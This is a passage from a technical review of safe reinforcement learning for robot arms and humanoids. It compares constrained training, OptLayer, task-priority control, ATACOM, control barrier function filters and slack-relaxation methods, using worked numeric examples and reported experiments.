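In the two-link example, the hand starts 0.30 m from the obstacle's centre and the padded radius is 0.20 m, so h is 0.10 m. If β is 0.02, h can shrink to 0.098 m during the next command without incurring a cost. At 0.5 m/s and 100 commands a second, a hand heading straight for the obstacle would reduce h to 0.095 m and incur a cost of 0.003 while still about 10 cm outside the padded disc.

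Wang and colleagues trained a walking policy for the Unitree G1 in simulation, using laser scans of its surroundings. They compared this barrier version with a policy that had only a reward penalty and with a P3O policy whose cost depended on distance alone (plain P3O). Over ten runs per policy on a six-metre obstacle course, the robot spent 1.7 seconds within 0.6 m of an obstacle with the reward penalty, 1.2 seconds with plain P3O and 0.8 seconds with the barrier version. In 30 trials among moving humanoids, the success rates were 56%, 70% and 86%, respectively. Under a hanging obstacle, however, the barrier version succeeded in 83% of trials, against 90% for plain P3O. The physical G1 also walked through a cluttered laboratory without collisions and moved away from a person who approached from behind.

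These results don't isolate the effect of the barrier cost, because only the barrier version also received rewards for approaching obstacles slowly and for keeping about 1.2 m from people. The robot also entered the unsafe zone even though the team had set its safety cost limits to zero. An expected cost of zero would mean no violations, since costs can't be negative. But with a limit of zero, P3O's cost term is active whenever the robot incurs any cost, so the algorithm behaves much like a fixed penalty of size κ. In the path example, a robot trained this way would take the wide path and still collide in 0.5% of reaches.

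Penalizing a fast approach should also work for arms, but not with the same numbers. Wang and colleagues set a margin of 0.8 m during training, while the target in the two-link example is only 0.12 m from the obstacle. Their formula also treats the robot as a single position that responds linearly to commands. An arm needs a value of h for every relevant pair of shapes, and the effect of a joint command on each gap changes with the arm's pose.

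### No bound for a single reach

*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) classes limits on expected cost as soft constraints because they permit very high-cost events that are rare enough. Such limits therefore do not guarantee that any individual reach will be safe.

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, replace the average with a damage budget for every run. The policy tracks its remaining budget, and the software calculates the smallest budget with which each action is safe, assuming the worst possible outcome at every step, however improbable. A budget of zero would forbid both routes in the path example, since either can end in a collision. A guarantee for every reach is therefore possible only if some action cannot lead to a collision, which requires assumptions such as a maximum speed for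 anything that enters the workspace.

### Collisions during learning

The robot also has to collide before training can estimate the cost of collisions. In the multiplier example, the first six policies all take the close path. If training evaluates each policy over 1,000 reaches, the robot collides about 600 times before it first tries the wide path. Castellano and colleagues warn that such methods may have no upper limit on violations during training.

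The standard reply is that simulated collisions hurt nobody. This is a good answer for the training phase, and Lee and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both relied on it, but it fails if the simulated costs are wrong. Suppose the wide path has a collision probability of 0.005 in simulation but 0.02 on the physical robot, perhaps because real people move differently from simulated ones. The mixed policy that exactly met the limit of 0.01 in simulation would then collide in about 2.4% of reaches on the robot. Khan and colleagues note that simulators are often too imprecise for transfer to real robots and that interaction with people is especially hard to model.

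The reply also fails if the robot keeps learning after it leaves the simulator, for example to adapt to a new gripper. Its collisions are then with real objects and people, and the multiplier rises only after those collisions have pushed the measured cost above the limit.

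## Restricting exploration so that the robot cannot hit things

To prevent collisions, engineers can put a calculation between the policy and the motors that adjusts every command so that the robot keeps the required gaps. Safe exploration, meaning trial and error without unsafe events, then no longer depends on what the robot has learned. Even the random output of an untrained network is turned into an acceptable motion. However, engineers have to supply information that the robot would otherwise have to learn in training, above all its own shape and the positions of the obstacles.

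### The nearest permitted command

OptLayer, which Pham and colleagues added to the end of a neural network, solves a small optimisation problem for each command:

minimise ½‖x − ã‖² subject to Gx ≤ h

Here ã is the change in joint angles that the network proposes, and x is the change that the robot makes. Each row of G and h expresses one limit, such as how far a joint can still turn before it reaches the end of its range. A problem with a squared objective and linear limits is called a quadratic program, and software can solve one of this size in milliseconds.

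The collision limit restricts how fast a gap may shrink:

ḋ ≥ −ξ(d − d_m)/(d_M − d_m)

Here d is the gap, ḋ is its rate of change, and d_m is the minimum gap. The limit takes effect when the gap falls below d_M, and ξ is the fastest approach permitted when the gap equals d_M. For a stationary obstacle, ḋ = nᵀJq̇, where n is the direction straight away from the obstacle and the Jacobian matrix J converts the joint velocities q̇ into the velocity of the nearest point on the arm. The limit is therefore linear in the joint velocities and fits into the quadratic program. It is a continuous form of the barrier condition that Wang and colleagues used as a training cost, but here the software enforces it.

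In the two-link example, let d_m = 0.07 m, the allowance calculated earlier, d_M = 0.17 m and ξ = 0.5 m/s. Suppose the gap is 0.10 m and a random command would move the hand towards the obstacle at 0.4 m/s and sideways at 0.3 m/s. The permitted approach speed is 0.5 × (0.10 − 0.07)/(0.17 − 0.07) = 0.15 m/s, so the nearest permitted hand velocity is 0.15 m/s towards the obstacle and still 0.3 m/s sideways. OptLayer measures nearness in joint angles, so its correction would usually change the sideways speed a little too.

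These settings must also not require the arm to decelerate faster than it can. A hand that approaches as fast as the limit permits has to slow down at up to ξ²/(d_M − d_m), or 2.5 m/s², half of what the example arm can manage. If the limit took effect only 4 cm outside the minimum gap, the arm would need to slow down at up to 6.25 m/s², which is more than it can manage, and it would overshoot.

Pham and colleagues tested the layer on a UR5, an industrial arm with six joints, fitted with a three-finger gripper. The arm had to reach a point past a spherical obstacle, under 36 joint limits and 20 collision limits. In 7,000 simulated episodes of up to 100 commands each, an arm without the layer learned to reach the point but kept colliding. None of the three versions trained with the layer ever collided. The layer added 4 milliseconds to a 60-millisecond step. Its effect on learning depended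 on which commands the team used to update the network. One version learned faster than the arm without the layer, and another never learned to reach the point.

On the physical arm, the policy trained without the layer knocked over a balloon that stood in front of the target, while a policy with the layer went around it. The robot then learned from scratch beside a cake and did not touch it in six hours of training. After each episode, the robot retraced its path to the starting pose, because moving there directly could have caused a collision. These results are good evidence that a real arm can learn to reach without collisions, but the target and the cake never moved, and the robot had access to their positions.

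### Avoidance first, reaching second

A second approach ranks the robot's tasks. Avoiding obstacles and joint limits comes first, and the learned reach may use only the freedom that remains. For two tasks, the standard formula is

q̇ = J₁⁺ė₁ + (I − J₁⁺J₁)q̇₂

The first term gives the joint velocities that the top-ranked task needs, where ė₁ is the desired rate of change for that task, J₁ is its Jacobian and J₁⁺ is the pseudoinverse of J₁. The matrix in brackets removes every component of the learned velocities q̇₂ that would disturb the top-ranked task. The remaining motions form the task's null space. For a seven-joint arm holding its hand still, the null space is the elbow swing mentioned earlier.

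If the top-ranked task in the two-link example is to keep the gap constant, only the sideways part of the random command (0.4 m/s forwards and 0.3 m/s sideways) remains. This is stricter than necessary, because the hand still has 3 cm to spare, and it also prevents the hand from backing away. Lundell, Krug and colleagues (2018), in *Safe-To-Explore State Spaces*, therefore state avoidance as an inequality. Their software solves one quadratic program per rank, and each program must leave the results of the higher ranks unchanged.

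They tested this in simulation on one seven-joint arm of the YuMi, a two-armed industrial robot. They ran ten trials per condition, and in each trial the arm had up to 300 attempts to learn a reach near an obstacle.

| Tasks ranked above the reach | Trials with a collision | Trials that learned the reach |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Obstacle avoidance | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Obstacle avoidance, hand held on a plane | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

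Giving obstacle avoidance top priority removed the collisions but did not help the arm learn. Holding the hand on a plane reduced the policy from 747 adjustable parameters to 98, and the arm then learned the reach after an average of 84.4 attempts. Some of that improvement may have come from the team also lowering the setting for the initial size of the random variations from 4 to 0.001.

The physical YuMi learned to grasp a box after 16.3 attempts on average and an oddly shaped toy after 39, and it succeeded in all ten trials with each. These numbers are low because engineers had specified most of the movement. Higher-ranked tasks kept the gripper upright, pointed it at the object and held it on an imaginary cylinder around it. The robot had to learn only where on the cylinder to approach, so it searched one dimension for the box and two for the toy. The learned policies are local, so turning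 the object would probably require retraining.

*Null space based efficient reinforcement learning with hierarchical safety constraints* extends the approach to other learning tasks and adds a penalty when the policy's output violates a higher-ranked constraint. All its tests were in simulation.

### Moving along the constraint manifold

ATACOM ("acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold") builds the limits into the actions, so the software doesn't have to solve an optimisation problem at each step. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extended an earlier version to mobile robots and moving obstacles.

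The method starts from constraints of the form k(s) ≤ 0, where s is the state. For a minimum gap of 0.07 m, k is 0.07 − d. Adding a slack variable μ ≥ 0 turns the inequality into an equation:

k(s) + μ = 0

In this example μ is the clearance left beyond the minimum gap. All combinations of state and slack that satisfy the equation form a surface, the constraint manifold. Its tangent space at any point contains the directions in which the robot can move without leaving the surface.

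The slack also needs a rule that prevents it from becoming negative. Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, use μ̇ = α(μ)u_μ, where u_μ is an artificial command and α is zero when μ is zero. The slack changes more slowly as it shrinks, and with bounded commands it never reaches zero in finite time. The full command is

[u_s, u_μ] = −J_u⁺ψ − λJ_u⁺c + B_u u

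Here u is the policy's output, u_s is the command sent to the robot, and J_u describes how both commands affect the constraints. The first term cancels ψ, the change in the constraints that would happen without any command. The second term pulls the system back if c = k(s) + μ is no longer zero, and λ sets how strongly it pulls. In the third term, the columns of B_u span the permitted directions, so any value of u, including a random one, produces motion along the surface.

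When there is only one gap to maintain and the software sets the hand's velocity directly, the projection in the 2022 version multiplies the approach speed by α²/(1 + α²). A common choice for α is e^(βμ) − 1, where μ is the remaining clearance. If β is 20 per metre, a command to approach at 0.4 m/s becomes 0.39 m/s with 10 cm of clearance, 0.16 m/s with 3 cm and 0.02 m/s with 1 cm. The projection does not affect sideways motion. A smaller β slows the hand earlier.

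The 2022 team used ATACOM on TIAGo++, a two-armed robot on a wheeled base. A neural network estimated the distance from nine points along the arm to a table, a shelf or a person. The shelf task had 34 constraints. The robot learned in simulation, and ATACOM stayed active when the team moved the policies to the physical robot. In 25 trials at a real bookcase, the hand came within 10 cm of each of two objects and stayed there for two seconds about 90% of the time, without a collision.

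In another 25 trials, the robot delivered a cup while a person reached for things on the same table and ignored the robot. The robot spilled the contents in one trial and never touched the person. The closest distance between them averaged 18.5 cm. Liu and colleagues describe this as 100% safety, but 25 trials are too few to establish that. If the true collision rate were 11%, about one in 20 sets of 25 trials would still have no collisions.

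In simulated training for the same task, the robot still collided 9.2 times on average in two million steps. At 30 commands a second, the rate in the shelf task, this is about one collision every two hours. That is low for a robot that begins with random commands, but too high for training beside a real person. The physical trials also relied on a motion-capture system to locate the person and the objects, which a humanoid in a kitchen would not have.

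The 2024 paper proves that ATACOM keeps a system within its constraints if the model is accurate and some further conditions hold. It also shows that bounded disturbances cause only bounded violations. In its experiments, a physical robot kept learning while it played air hockey, a fast game with frequent contact. Earlier ATACOM work had only run finished policies on hardware.

In the example above, the projection also slows a commanded retreat from 0.4 m/s to 0.02 m/s at 1 cm of clearance, so an arm that has come close to an obstacle tends to stay there. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) corrects this weakness. Its version, ATACOM-DC, calculates whether a command would bring the robot closer to each constraint and ignores those it would move away from.

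They compared the two versions on simulated air hockey and drone tasks, with 15 training runs per method. The new version learned faster, usually performed better, and generally had a similar number of violations or fewer. In the first stage of training, however, the extra freedom led to more violations. This matters for a robot that learns from scratch on hardware, because it would go through that stage among real objects. The researchers also suggest that faster motion can cause small violations because their model leaves out motor torques and the low-level controller.

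### Exploring with a collision reflex on the iCub

The methods above aim to make forbidden motions impossible. Researchers using the iCub, a child-sized humanoid, let the robot attempt such motions and learn from how a protective layer deflected them. In *Reflexive Collision Response with Virtual Skin*, Frank, Förster and Schmidhuber argued that existing methods could either build knowledge through exploration or react to a changing environment, but not both. Frank, Leitner and colleagues later presented the software used as the iCub's reactive layer in *The Modular Behavioral Environment for Humanoids and other Robots (MoBeE)*.

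MoBeE keeps a geometric model of the robot and its workspace up to date while the robot moves. When a part of the body comes too close to an obstacle, the software calculates a fictitious force that pushes the body away and moves the joints as if that force were real. The robot then moves around the obstacle or stops before reaching it.

In *Curiosity driven reinforcement learning for motion planning on humanoids* (2014), Frank, Leitner and colleagues put a learning program on top of this layer. The program is "curious" because its reward depends on how much it learns, so it tries movements whose outcomes it cannot yet predict. It controls the physical iCub and builds a model from where each attempted movement ends. If the robot tries ten times to move from pose A to pose B, and the layer deflects it to pose C eight times because a bottle is in the way, the model assigns a probability of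 0.2 to arriving at B and 0.8 to arriving at C. Engineers can use such a model to plan a route to a pose from which the hand can reach an object.

Deflections therefore become useful data, and the robot learns about its limits on hardware without a simulator. However, the learned probabilities apply only to the scene in which the robot collected them. If somebody moves the bottle, the reflex can respond once the geometric model is updated, but the learned route may still lead towards the bottle's new position. A fictitious force also protects less reliably than a hard limit, because it may stop a slow arm in time but not a fast one.

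### What each method needs, and how it fails

| Method | Knowledge of the robot | Knowledge of the surroundings | When constraints conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptLayer | Geometry and joint limits, plus masses if torque is limited | Gap and direction to each obstacle | No permitted command exists |
| Task priority | Geometry and a ranking of tasks | Surfaces to avoid | The software spreads the violation |
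| ATACOM | How commands change the state | A smooth distance function and obstacle velocities | The proof no longer applies |
| MoBeE | Geometry | A geometric model of the workspace | Opposing forces can cancel |

None of the four methods has to learn what a collision is, so they can protect a robot starting with its first command. Learning the constraint from data removes some of the preparation, but collisions happen again. Magliano and colleagues tested a variant of ATACOM that learns the constraint, and much of its unsafe behaviour came from an initial period in which the robot moved without effective constraints.

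All four methods also depend on the arm following its commands closely. If the joints overshoot their speed limit, as they did on the physical G1, a command that satisfies the constraints can still produce a motion that violates them.

Constraints conflict easily in narrow spaces. If an opening is too narrow for the forearm to keep its margin on both sides, any output from OptLayer will violate at least one constraint. The method of Lundell and colleagues handles this better because it adds a slack term to each constraint and minimizes the slack, which keeps the arm in the middle of the opening. But because the constraints have slack, the method does not strictly guarantee avoidance, even when avoidance is ranked highest.

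The proof for ATACOM requires that the robot can satisfy all constraints independently when they are at their limits, so there cannot be more constraints than motors. Two walls facing each other break this condition even for a seven-joint arm. Liu and colleagues also note in the 2024 paper that the condition is not sufficient when the motors have limits of their own. A humanoid must also keep its balance while reaching, a constraint that the UR5 and TIAGo++ did not have.

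Some postures make a constraint impossible to satisfy. If the two-link arm is fully stretched towards an obstacle, turning either joint moves the hand sideways at first, so nᵀJ is zero and the hand cannot back away. Near this posture, it can back away only slowly. With the elbow bent by 10 degrees, pulling the hand back at 0.1 m/s requires an elbow speed of 3.8 rad/s, which is above the limit of 2.5 rad/s used to train the G1 policy. Lundell and colleagues penalise high joint speeds to keep the arm stable in such postures, but the arm may then complete only part of the avoidance task. Engineers can avoid the problem by limiting how far the elbow may straighten, though this shortens the arm's reach.

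A fast obstacle can cross the safety margin between two commands, because the software corrects the arm only once per command. The UR5 experiment ran at ten commands a second, so a person walking at the 1.6 m/s used earlier would cover 16 cm between commands, more than twice the 7 cm margin in the example. At 30 commands a second the person would cover 5.3 cm, and at 100 commands a second 1.6 cm.

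ATACOM and OptLayer's collision limit can both account for an obstacle's velocity, but even with a faster loop, an arm limited to 0.5 m/s cannot outrun a person moving three times as fast. The separation distances given earlier allow for this by including the person's movement.

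## Correcting each command with a control barrier function

OptLayer's limit on approach speed is one case of a control barrier function, from which Wang and colleagues derived their cost function for training. A control barrier function turns a requirement on the robot's state into a limit on its next command, and the robot provably stays in the safe set as long as every command respects that limit. Engineers usually place it after a trained policy as a safety filter, so the policy needs no retraining when a new obstacle appears.

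### From the safe set to the permitted command

The filter starts from a function h of the robot's state that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. For the hand of the two-link arm, a convenient choice is

h = ‖p − c‖² − 0.04

where p is the position of the hand, c is the centre of the obstacle, and 0.04 is the square of the 0.20 m padded radius. At the start, the hand is 0.30 m from the centre, so h = 0.09 − 0.04 = 0.05. The barrier condition limits how fast h may fall:

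ḣ ≥ −αh

Here α is a positive constant. The value of h can fall quickly far from the obstacle, but it cannot fall at the edge of the padded disc, where h = 0.

To see why this keeps the hand outside the disc, multiply h by e^(αt). The derivative of the product is e^(αt)(ḣ + αh), which the condition makes zero or positive, so the product never drops below its starting value. Therefore

h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt)

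and a hand that starts with h ≥ 0 keeps h ≥ 0. Control engineers call such a safe set forward invariant. The argument requires some command that satisfies the condition in every state, which Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, make part of the definition of a control barrier function. If the software sets the hand's velocity directly and the obstacle is stationary, stopping is always such a command, since it gives ḣ = 0.

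The filter finds the nearest permitted velocity v to the policy's command v_π with a quadratic program:

minimise ‖v − v_π‖² subject to ∇h·v ≥ −αh

With only one constraint, the answer has a formula. If v_π breaks the condition, then

v = v_π + [(−αh − ∇h·v_π)/‖∇h‖²]∇h

Suppose α is 2 per second and the policy commands 0.5 m/s straight at the obstacle. The gradient ∇h is 2(p − c) = (−0.6, 0), so h would fall by 0.3 per second, but the condition allows a fall of only 2 × 0.05 = 0.1 per second. The program therefore cuts the speed towards the obstacle to 0.1/0.6 = 0.167 m/s. This limit drops to 0.09 m/s at 0.25 m from the centre and 0.02 m/s at 0.21 m. After three seconds the hand is still 0.3 mm outside the disc.

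With a cautious α of 2, a hand moving at 0.5 m/s would start to slow 0.57 m from the centre. A larger α lets the hand come closer before slowing but, like a late limit in OptLayer, requires harder braking. The example arm can brake at 5 m/s², which is enough for α = 10, where braking reaches 4.0 m/s², but not for α = 20, where it reaches 8.9 m/s².

If the obstacle moves, its velocity enters ḣ too. An obstacle approaching at 0.2 m/s exceeds the permitted closing speed of 0.167 m/s even if the hand stops, so the hand has to back away at a speed of at least 0.033 m/s.

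### From hand velocity to joint velocities

The software commands joints, not the hand. Since the hand's velocity is Jq̇, where J is the Jacobian, the condition becomes

∇hᵀJq̇ ≥ −αh

This condition is still linear in the joint velocities, so the quadratic program keeps its form. With the elbow of the example arm at (0.29, 0.08), the condition is 0.21q̇₁ + 0.16q̇₂ ≥ −0.10. Moving the hand straight at the obstacle at 0.5 m/s requires joint velocities of −0.78 and −0.85 rad/s, and the nearest permitted pair is −0.18 and −0.39 rad/s. The hand then approaches at 0.167 m/s, as before, but it also drifts sideways, away from the target, at 0.027 m/s, because the program minimizes the change to the joint velocities rather than the change to the hand's motion.

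Morton, Mohnot and Pavone (2026), in *Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots*, avoid this drift by having the program minimise the change in how the hands, the raised feet and the centre of mass move before it accounts for the remaining joint motion. They also restrict the program to motions that keep the standing feet in place. Without this restriction, the program solved a leaning task on the Unitree G1 by lifting the feet off the floor.

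Every other part of the robot needs its own condition with its own Jacobian. In *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching*, Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026) filter the arm commands of a person operating a G1 through a headset. The robot has to use a tool to flip one wall switch without touching the switch next to it. The filter requires 5 cm between each of the eight corners of the tool head and each of three boxes: the neighbouring switch and two pieces of wall. It checks these gaps at the measured pose and at the last commanded one, which makes 48 conditions on 14 joint velocities. In 12 rounds on the physical robot, the tool operated the right switch ten times and never operated the wrong one. The filter does not cover the forearm, so it would not prevent an elbow from hitting the wall.

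### Stalling in front of the obstacle

The barrier condition does not depend on the target. If the policy keeps commanding 0.5 m/s straight at the obstacle, the hand slows as it nears the padded disc and stops at the edge, where the filter removes the whole command. With the hand stopped, the policy's inputs hardly change, so the policy keeps sending the same command until time runs out.

A policy that heads for the target at (0.45, 0.10) avoids this problem. Its first command is 0.384 m/s towards the obstacle and 0.320 m/s sideways. The filter reduces only the speed towards the obstacle, to 0.167 m/s, and the hand slides past the obstacle on its way to the target.

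Whether a head-on stall lasts depends on how strongly the policy corrects small sideways errors. If the hand is at the edge of the disc but 1 cm off the line to the centre, 2.5 cm/s of the forward command points along the edge, so the hand begins to slide around the disc. A policy that tracks the straight line accurately, steering back at more than 2.5 cm/s for each centimetre of error, cancels this slide and keeps the hand stuck.

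Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020) proved in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* that this can happen even to a point that moves exactly as commanded. Their program includes the pull towards the goal as a constraint that it may relax. Resting points can appear on the edge of the obstacle where that pull points straight into it, and the paper gives a condition under which nearby paths end there, based on how sharply the functions defining the pull and the obstacle curve. In their simulation, where the controller weighted sideways errors six times as heavily as forward ones, a point that started well to the side of a round obstacle still got stuck on it.

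One remedy rotates the pull towards the goal whenever it lines up with the obstacle, and this removed the unwanted resting point in simulation. A different quadratic program, in *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021), removes all unwanted resting points inside the safe set but only some of those on its boundary. *On the Stability of Undesirable Equilibria in the Quadratic Program Framework* (2024) reviews such remedies and notes that one of them can let the system leave the safe set if it stalls at the boundary.

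There is evidence of the same problem with a learned reaching policy. In *Towards Online Safety Corrections for Robotic Manipulation Policies*, Spalter, Roberts and Hiatt (2024) trained a simulated seven-joint arm to carry an object across a table, then put a new block on the table at run time. They corrected the policy with a quadratic program that, like a barrier-function method, looks for a motion close to the commanded one, but keeps a fixed minimum distance instead of using a barrier function.

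| Position of the new block | Collisions, policy alone | Collisions, corrected | Tasks completed, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the way | 100% | 0% | 83% |
| Partly in the way | 86% | 0% | 100% |
| Far from the path | 32% | 0% | 100% |

The 17% of failures with the block in the way include episodes where the arm found no path around it. For a robot near people, these failures are better than a collision in every episode, but they mean that a filter cannot replace a policy or planner that takes the obstacle into account.

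If the operator keeps pushing towards an obstacle, the switching filter of Liu and colleagues returns the arm to its starting pose instead of letting the tool rest at the boundary, even though a person could steer around the obstacle. The filter then waits for the operator to authorise another attempt. A learned policy could use the same rule, but it would probably stall again unless the next attempt were changed in some way.

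Planning further ahead also helps. *Geometry-Aware Predictive Safety Filters on Humanoids* (2025) plans a short trajectory that satisfies the barrier conditions, instead of correcting one command at a time. In a walking test, a G1 turned its body to fit through a gap that it could not have passed through in its original orientation. Planning the same way for a seven-joint arm means searching over many more motions.

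A filter that evaluates only the next command can also steer the robot around an obstacle in a bad way. Morton and colleagues describe a G1 walking under a bar at head height, which it can pass by crouching or leaning backwards. Both motions satisfy the barrier conditions at first, but leaning backwards makes the robot unstable.

### When the robot takes torques

Everything so far assumes that the arm moves at the commanded velocity. Motors produce torques, and a torque changes acceleration, so it doesn't appear in ḣ at all. The program has nothing to constrain until h has been differentiated twice. Engineers therefore define a second function,

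h₂ = ḣ + αh

and require ḣ₂ ≥ −α₂h₂, where α₂ is another positive constant. If h and h₂ both start at zero or above, the earlier argument keeps h₂ there, and h₂ ≥ 0 is exactly the original condition on h. The acceleration follows from the torque through the equation of motion given earlier, so the new condition is linear in the torque and the filter is again a quadratic program.

The set of permitted states is now smaller because it also depends on speed. At the starting position with α = 2, a hand already moving at 0.5 m/s towards the obstacle has h₂ = −0.3 + 0.1 = −0.2. This state is outside the set covered by the proof, although the arm could stop within 2.5 cm. At 0.167 m/s, h₂ is zero, and the hand has to brake at 0.24 m/s² or more. If the motors cannot supply the torque for that, no available command satisfies the condition. Designers can choose h to allow for the available braking,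 or learn it through reachability analysis, which computes the states from which the robot can stay safe.

Filtering torques requires a good model of the robot's masses and of which feet are on the ground, while filtering velocities assumes that the robot will follow them. Morton and colleagues compared the two on a simulated G1 controlled by policies that reinforcement learning had trained to copy human motion. One filter corrected the reference motion before it reached the policy, and the other corrected the torques that followed from the policy's output. In one task the arms crossed in front of the body, and in the other a hand chopped down towards a table it was not allowed to reach. The researchers ran 100 trials for each method and task at between half and twice the normal speed. For the policy called TWIST2, the averages were:

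| Filter | Arms crossing: time in violation | Chop: time in violation | Chop: deepest violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.6% | 20.6% | 424 mm |
| Reference velocities | 8.5% | 12.6% | 100 mm |
| Torques | 0.35% | 0.28% | 0.09 mm |
| Both | 0.02% | 0.05% | 0.02 mm |

The velocity filter made the reference motion safe, but the policy overshot it. For reaching, this is a strong reason to filter more than the target that a whole-body controller receives. With a second policy, SONIC, the hand violated the safety constraint 3.1% of the time during the chop when only the torque filter was used, and 0.29% of the time with both filters.

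On the physical G1, the torque filter alone allowed small violations during fast motion, which the team attributes to errors in its model. The combination worked best. These results depend on knowing the table's position exactly, and the team tested the torque filter only with both feet known to be on the floor. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) tightens the condition so that a bounded disturbance can push the robot only a bounded distance outside the safe set.

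### When the filter runs in steps

The proof also assumes that the filter corrects the command continuously. A computer holds each command for a time Δt, so the condition takes the step-by-step form that Wang and colleagues used, with β = αΔt:

h_next ≥ (1 − αΔt)h_now

The factor 1 − αΔt must not be negative, so α cannot exceed 1/Δt, which is 100 at 100 commands a second. If α were 200, a hand 3 mm outside the padded disc could still move toward it at the full 0.5 m/s and would end the step 2 mm inside.

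Even with a suitable α, the program's prediction of h is slightly wrong, because it is linear while turning joints move the hand along an arc. Yang and colleagues show that this error shrinks faster than the step. Morton and colleagues describe it as negligible at about 1,000 steps a second, but say that at about 50 it can cause noticeable violations or make the robot jitter at the boundary. Their filters ran at 1,000 steps a second or more on a desktop computer, even with over 300 constraints.

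The switching filter runs at only 50 steps a second, so Liu and colleagues check every corrected command again. The software computes the pose the command would produce and tests whether any gap would shrink by more than 35% of what remains above the margin. If so, it tries a half, a quarter and an eighth of the motion. The arm holds its last commanded position if none of these passes, or if the quadratic program takes too long to solve. Holding still is reasonable in front of a wall, but not when something is moving towards the arm.

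### Why the program can have no solution

A robot that takes velocity commands can always satisfy all its conditions by standing still, as long as its surroundings are stationary and every h is zero or positive. Standing still may not be enough when an obstacle moves, or when the robot is already inside a margin, perhaps because the cameras have corrected the position of a shelf. Inside a margin, h is negative, so −αh is positive and the robot must move away to satisfy the condition. Sometimes no command can satisfy two such conditions at once.

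The 10 cm forearm from earlier needs a 5 cm margin on each side, so an 18 cm opening is 2 cm too narrow for it. If h is the gap minus the margin, h is −0.01 m for both walls when the forearm is in the middle. With α = 2, the forearm then has to move away from each wall at 2 cm/s or more, and no sideways velocity satisfies both constraints.

*Dexterous Safe Control for Humanoids in Cluttered Environments* addresses this problem on the G1. It uses a related rule, the safe set algorithm, which requires any gap smaller than the minimum to grow at 0.5 m/s or more. In its largest simulated tasks, the controller can adjust only 20 velocities to control 950 distances between 19 spheres on the robot and 50 obstacles, as well as the self-collision pairs.

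The paper distinguishes several causes of failure. Sometimes a collision is physically unavoidable, for example when something moves towards a robot boxed in by other obstacles. Sometimes a safe motion exists but the rule excludes it, as with the forearm between two walls, which could slide out through the opening. The arm's posture also determines how fast the hand can move. In the paper's example, a more extended arm can retreat at a speed that a less extended one cannot reach. Morton and colleagues add that a legged robot whose program keeps both feet in place may be unable to avoid an approaching obstacle without taking a step. Their rule for starting a step works in most cases but is not guaranteed to.

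### Relaxing the limits with the Projected Safe Set Algorithm

The simplest remedy is to add slack, as Lundell and colleagues did. Each condition gets a variable sᵢ ≥ 0,

∇hᵢᵀJᵢq̇ ≥ −αhᵢ − sᵢ

and the program minimises the change to the policy's command plus a weighted sum of the squared slacks. The result depends on the weight w. Suppose the policy pushes the forearm in the opening towards one wall at 10 cm/s, and the program minimises (v − 0.10)² + (w/2)(s₁² + s₂²), where v is the sideways velocity. With w = 1, the forearm sets off at 6 cm/s and hits the wall. With w = 10, it settles half a centimetre from the middle. A squared price also leads the program to give up a little safety when the constraints do not conflict, because a very small violation costs almost nothing.

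The Projected Safe Set Algorithm removes this trade by solving two programs in turn. The first ignores the policy and finds the smallest slacks for which any permitted command exists:

minimise ½‖s‖² over q̇ and s, subject to the relaxed conditions and the joint speed limits

The second program fixes those slacks and finds the permitted command closest to the policy's. In the opening, the first program sets both slacks to 2 cm/s, which leaves zero as the only sideways velocity. The second program still lets the forearm move freely along the walls, either to withdraw or to reach further in. If the original conditions have a solution, all slacks are zero and the command is the same as it would be without them.

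The researchers tested the method on eight simulated tasks in which the G1's wrists had to reach a series of goals among spheres of 5 cm radius. The tasks had between 5 and 50 spheres, which were stationary or drifted at random, and the robot's base was fixed or mobile. Each method ran for 2,000 steps per task. Programs more often had no solution when there were more obstacles, when the obstacles moved and when the base was fixed.

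The ordinary safe set algorithm passed the unsafe command to the robot whenever it found no solution, and produced the largest violations. The version with a weighted penalty did much better, and the two-stage method had the smallest violations. The team then tried 54 penalty weights per task. With a good weight, the penalty version could match the two-stage method, but the best weight differed between tasks, so an engineer would have to retune it for each new scene.

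On the physical G1, an operator wearing an Apple Vision Pro headset guided both arms into a cabinet with a tight opening and deliberately made risky movements. The filter prevented collisions from several kinds of operator error, but it had to relax some constraints to do so. This was a demonstration and did not measure a collision rate, and the headset, not the robot, located the cabinet. The simulations and the filter both assumed that the joints follow their commanded velocities, which did not hold in the tests by Morton and colleagues.

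### What relaxing a constraint costs

With slack s, the condition guarantees only ḣ ≥ −αh − s, so h can fall to −s/α if the slack stays constant. For the forearm in the opening, this is −0.02/2 = −0.01 m, which is the 1 cm of margin missing on each side. A constant slack of 10 cm/s would let h fall to −0.05 m, which uses up the whole margin and lets the arm touch the wall.

The bound is of little help in advance, because the slack depends on where the obstacles are and how they move. *Dexterous Safe Control for Humanoids in Cluttered Environments* therefore states that once a constraint needs relaxing, the violation has no bound and no guarantee holds. "Smallest violation" also refers only to the present step, so the least harmful command now can lead to a position where every later command is worse.

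The smallest total violation may not be the safest. In the tests, every constraint had the same weight, so losing a centimetre of clearance from a shelf counted as much as losing one from a person's face. The paper suggests heavier weights for more critical constraints, such as those on a link with a powerful motor, but leaves the choice of weights to future work.

Liu and colleagues use barrier conditions that never need relaxation, because standing still satisfies all of them. When the tool is already inside the margin, their filter doesn't let it go deeper but doesn't require it to move out either. The tool can therefore stay too close to the switch until something else moves it.

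## Keeping a safe stop or escape available

A robot with a barrier-function filter can reach a state in which no command satisfies all the filter's conditions. Engineers can avoid this by having the filter accept a command only if it leaves the robot a safe way to stop or escape, called a fallback behaviour.

### The loop and its proof

The robot starts at rest, touching nothing. At each step, the software does the following:

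1. It predicts the motion that the policy's next command would produce.
2. It adds a fallback to the end of that motion, for example braking until every joint stands still.
3. It checks the whole sequence for collisions.
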